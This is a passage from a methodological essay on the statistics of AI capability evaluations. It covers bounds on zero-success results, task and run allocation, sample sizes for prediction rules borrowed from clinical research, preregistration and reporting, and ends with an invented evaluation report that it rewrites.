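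Evaluators should also plan for an occasional pass. A system with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of passing at least one of 59 tasks, and a single pass would raise the upper limit above 5%. With 93 tasks, the evaluator can allow one pass and still support a limit of 5%. The same system would then have a 76% chance of meeting that standard. The evaluator has to choose the numbers of tasks and allowed passes before the test.

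Repeated runs don't count as extra tasks. If a system fails six runs on each of 20 tasks, putting 120 into the formula gives a limit of 2.5%. That limit is correct only if the system has the same chance of success on every task. METR's data are closer to the case where a system always passes some tasks and always fails others. In that case, the extra runs add nothing and the limit stays at 14%.

When a claim is about one task, such as a specific attack, the sample is the set of runs on that task. If all 20 runs of an attack fail, the upper bound on its success rate is 14%, but this result gives no bound for other attacks.

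Developers often report zero successes without making clear what they counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs on one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google made 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its complexity, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. An analyst has to define what one attempt is before using any of these counts in a formula for independent attempts.

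Reporting only "0%" is even less informative. Two successes in 500 attempts also round to 0%, but they raise the upper limit to 1.3%, from 0.6% with no successes.

### Choosing tasks for a success curve

Tasks near the threshold do most to determine where it lies. If the slope b of a logistic curve is known, one run on a task with success rate p contributes

b² × p(1 − p)

to the precision of the estimated log threshold, where precision means 1 divided by the variance. This quantity, the Fisher information, is greatest at a success rate of 50%. The table assumes a threshold of 12 hours and a slope of 0.84. The last column gives the number of unrelated tasks, with one run each, needed for a 95% interval from half the threshold to twice the threshold.

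| Success rate on the tasks | Task length | Information per task, relative to the first row | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 100% | 46 |
| 80% | 2 h 18 min | 64% | 71 |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 36% | 126 |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 4% | 1,145 |

The top row isn't always the best choice, because a larger set of short tasks can take less specialist time. Timing three people on each of 46 twelve-hour tasks would take about 1,700 hours of specialist work, while timing three people on each of 126 tasks of 53 minutes would take about 330. But the shorter tasks locate a 12-hour threshold only if the curve keeps the assumed shape and slope from 53 minutes to 12 hours. An evaluator who doubts that needs tasks on both sides of the threshold.

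When the slope is also unknown, the most informative design for estimating both the threshold and the slope uses two task lengths, with half the tasks at a length where the system succeeds about 82% of the time and half where it succeeds about 18%. In this example, those lengths would be about 2 hours and 75 hours.

Nobody knows the threshold before the test, so it makes sense to work in two stages. The evaluator first runs a small set of tasks covering a wide range of lengths to get a rough estimate of the threshold, then commissions more tasks with lengths near it. Schools and licensing boards do something similar with computerised adaptive testing, which Truong and Koyejo include among their methods for efficient AI evaluation. Adaptive testing picks each question from an existing bank, so it saves testing time. With long tasks, the evaluator saves more by not writing and timing uninformative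 ones. The evaluator should choose the new tasks by length and subject, since choosing them by whether the system passes would bias the estimate.

### More tasks or more runs

Since runs on the same task tend to agree, a new task adds more information than another run on an old one, but it also costs more. Let ρ be the correlation between runs on a task. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

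r = √((cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The correlation varies between test sets. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, found 0.48 in a pilot. The table compares this with the 0.7 used earlier to illustrate METR's repeated runs. It assumes that a task costs as much as 100 runs and that the budget would pay for 10,000 runs.

| Runs per task | Tasks affordable | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.7 | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.48 |
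|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 115 | 132 |
| 6 | 94 | 125 | 166 |
| 20 | 83 | 116 | 164 |
| 60 | 62 | 88 | 127 |

About three to 20 runs per task give similar precision, so a rough guess at the costs is enough. If the evaluator will use the same tasks for ten AI systems, the cost of writing them falls to a tenth per system. With a correlation of 0.7, the best number of runs per task then falls from six or seven to two, and the money saved can pay for more tasks.

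### How many AI systems a prediction rule needs

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) gives three criteria for the number of patients needed to develop a prediction rule in medicine. The same criteria apply to the number of AI systems needed to develop a rule that compares systems.

The first is that the rule should need little shrinkage, with a shrinkage factor S of at least 0.9. The sample size this requires is

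n = k / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where k is the number of candidate coefficients. R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures how much better the rule fits than the overall average does. Its maximum is below 1 for yes-or-no outcomes: 0.75 when half the cases have the outcome, and 0.33 when 5% do. Dividing R² by its maximum gives Nagelkerke's R², which runs from 0 to 1 and serves as the share of variation explained.

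The second criterion limits optimism. The apparent Nagelkerke R² should exceed the corrected one by no more than 0.05, which requires

S ≥ R² / (R² + 0.05 × maximum R²)

If this gives a value of S above 0.9, the analyst puts the higher value into the first formula.

The third criterion is that the sample should fix the average risk to within 5 percentage points. If a share q of cases has the outcome, this takes

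n = (1.96/0.05)² × q(1 − q)

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict which AI systems will complete a simulated attack. Half of the systems complete it, and the benchmark scores together explain half the variation, so R² is 0.375.

| Criterion | 1 candidate measure | 5 candidate measures | 40 candidate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little shrinkage | 19 systems | 93 systems | 743 systems |
| Small optimism | 21 systems | 104 systems | 828 systems |
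| Precise average risk | 385 systems | 385 systems | 385 systems |
| **Minimum to meet all three** | **385** | **385** | **828** |

A sample of 12 AI systems is about one-seventieth of the number needed for 40 measures. Even with no measures, 12 systems can estimate the average risk only to within 28 percentage points. A margin of 10 points instead of 5 would still require 96 systems.

A dozen systems come closer to meeting the first two criteria when the analyst names a single measure in advance. The data could then give a rough idea of whether the measure is related to the outcome, though not reliable probabilities. But the assumption that one measure explains half the variation is generous. When there is no earlier study, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15%, which raises the number of systems needed to meet the first criterion with one measure from 19 to 75.

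Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that k includes every coefficient the analyst considers, not just those in the final rule. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, also counts transformations and interactions. The required sample grows quickly as coefficients are added. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, a plan for predicting poor pregnancy outcomes, has 118 candidate coefficients and requires 12,196 deliveries.

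When the data already exist, one can instead use the formula to calculate how many candidate coefficients the sample is large enough to support. In the example above, 12 systems are enough for about 0.6 of a coefficient.

These minimums can be too low when a rule separates the groups well. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, when 20% of cases had the outcome and the true AUC was 0.75, the criteria gave a minimum of 655 cases, but stable calibration required 750. With an AUC of 0.90, the criteria gave a minimum of 255, but stable calibration required 482.

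Meeting the criteria also doesn't guarantee a good rule from any one sample. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, found that at the minimum sample size, overfitting was small on average but performance still varied between samples. They recommend using the bootstrap to report this variation as well as the average.

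### Why ten events per variable is a poor guide

Many researchers still use the older rule of ten events per variable. A comparison of 20 AI systems, ten of which complete an attack, satisfies this rule for one variable, but its estimate of the average risk is still uncertain by 22 percentage points in either direction.

The evidence for the rule was always weak. A 2016 paper by van Smeden and colleagues examined three well-known simulation studies with conflicting conclusions. One found no major problems above ten events per variable, another found serious problems mainly between two and four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. The studies disagreed partly because they handled simulated samples with separation differently. A few such samples can dominate the average error, but discarding them removes the samples with the strongest apparent effects.

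Van Smeden and colleagues later simulated 4,032 scenarios. Events per variable alone accounted for 28% to 43% of the variation in prediction error between scenarios. Total sample size, the share of cases with the outcome and the number of candidate predictors together accounted for at least 93%.

The number of events needed also depends on how well the predictors predict the outcome. In two worked examples by Riley and colleagues, a model for diagnosing Chagas disease needed 4.8 events per coefficient, where an earlier model had predicted well. A model for predicting the return of blood clots needed 23, where an earlier model had explained little of the variation.

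Researchers can also apply the rule to the wrong count. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a study that planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. The study had 115 patients, but only 18 had the outcome, about three for each of the model's six variables. The researchers disclosed the mistake and called the model exploratory. An evaluator makes the same mistake by applying the rule to the number of AI systems when only a few of them have shown the outcome.

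### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated copy of their plan before they see the results. For a capability threshold, they specify the outcome, the measure, the rules for excluding systems or tasks, the curve they will fit and the method for calculating the interval. They also specify when they will stop testing, because adding tasks until the result looks right is another way of selecting the result.

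An analyst can still explore before preregistering, for example by trying 40 measures on the existing systems, writing down the best one and its cut-off, and testing them on the next few releases. The plan also needs a simple baseline for comparison, and release date is suitable given the confounding described earlier. Only systems for which the two predictions differ can show whether the benchmark predicts anything that release date doesn't.

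Plans sometimes have to change, for example because a developer withdraws a system or a task turns out to be broken. The evaluator should then report the change and, where possible, give the result under the original plan too.

### Choosing an analysis

For a threshold across AI systems, the following procedure avoids fitting more than the sample allows:

1. Count closely related systems as one. Then count how many systems show the outcome and how many don't.
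2. If there are fewer than about 20 systems in total, or fewer than five on either side, don't fit a curve. Report the highest score among the failing systems and the lowest among the passing ones. Do the same if the measure splits any sample perfectly. If the scores overlap, report the range of the overlap.
3. If the sample is larger and there was a good reason to name one measure in advance, fit a logistic curve to that measure with Firth's correction. Report the threshold and its interval, but give probabilities for individual systems only if the sample meets the criteria of Riley and colleagues.
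4. If several measures seem equally plausible, combine them before looking at the outcomes, and treat the index as the single measure in step 3. For a specialised danger, use an index for that field.
5. If someone has already screened the measures against the outcomes, treat the winner as a hypothesis. Fix its cut-off and test it on new systems.
6. Collect more data if the company would act differently at the two ends of the gap or interval. Systems that score inside that range are the most useful, as are systems for which the competing measures disagree.

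The minimum of 20 systems comes from the calculation for one measure that explains half the variation, and a weaker measure needs more. The minimum of five on each side is a judgement. Both minimums are approximate.

Step 6 can also show that no more data are needed. If a company would add the same safeguards whether the threshold was 34 or 49, narrowing the gap wouldn't change its decision.

The default way to estimate one AI system's time horizon is to fit a logistic curve with a slope shared across systems. If the system passes nearly all the longest tasks, the evaluator should report a lower limit for the time horizon and write longer tasks instead of trying more curves.

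### What to report

Researchers who follow TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, explain how they arrived at their sample size. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, also covers models built with machine learning. Even in medicine, samples are often too small. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) cites a review in which 67% of studies were judged to be at high risk of bias for this reason.

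The same approach to reporting, applied to capability thresholds, means stating:

- **The sample.** Give the number of tasks, task families, runs and unrelated AI systems, how many systems showed the outcome, and the reason for stopping there.
- **Every measure tried.** Include alternative scores, definitions of the outcome and set-ups, even those that didn't work.
- **The selection steps.** Describe them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and say which ones came before the results.
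- **The unit resampled.** Say whether the bootstrap or cross-validation left out runs, tasks, families, systems or developers.
- **Apparent and corrected performance.** Give both, and say whether the correction repeated the screening. If the sample is too small for a correction, say so.
- **The interval.** State its level and the sources of error it leaves out, such as errors in human task times.
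- **Sensitivity to the curve.** Give the threshold under at least one other reasonable curve, such as one with a separate slope for each system if the main fit uses a shared slope.

A sample-size calculation done after a study can show that the study was too small, but it can't justify the size. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration* uses such a calculation well. The researchers found that they would have needed 425 patients under one plausible assumption, and 279 just to estimate the average risk. They had fewer than 279. They reported a corrected calibration slope of 0.73 and concluded that the model could not give reliable risks for individual patients.

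### A weak report, rewritten

The following invented report uses the earlier example of eight AI systems, three of which completed a simulated attack:

> Our hacking benchmark predicts with 100% accuracy which AI systems can complete the attack. The danger threshold is a score of 41.5. Our new system scores 38 and failed the attack in every test, so it is below the threshold.

The threshold of 41.5 is only the midpoint of a gap, and the report leaves out both the search that produced it and the number of tests. A sound version would be:

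> We compared eight AI systems, each built on a different language model, and three completed the attack. We tried 40 benchmark scores and chose the hacking score after seeing the results. Eleven of the 40 separated the successes from the failures perfectly, and so did release date, so we cannot tell which of them matters. The highest hacking score among the failures was 34 and the lowest among the successes was 49, and any cut-off between them fits equally well. A logistic curve gives an approximate 95% interval of 30 to 52 for the cut-off, which does not account for our search across scores. The apparent accuracy is 100%, and we give no corrected figure because three successes are too few for cross-validation or the bootstrap. Our new system scores 38, inside the gap, so its score does not show whether it can complete the attack. It failed in 20 independent runs, which puts an upper 95%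 limit of 14% on its success rate with the set-up we used. We did not test other attacks. We are keeping the stronger safeguards in place and have registered a cut-off of 41.5, with release date as the rival predictor, to test on the next six systems.
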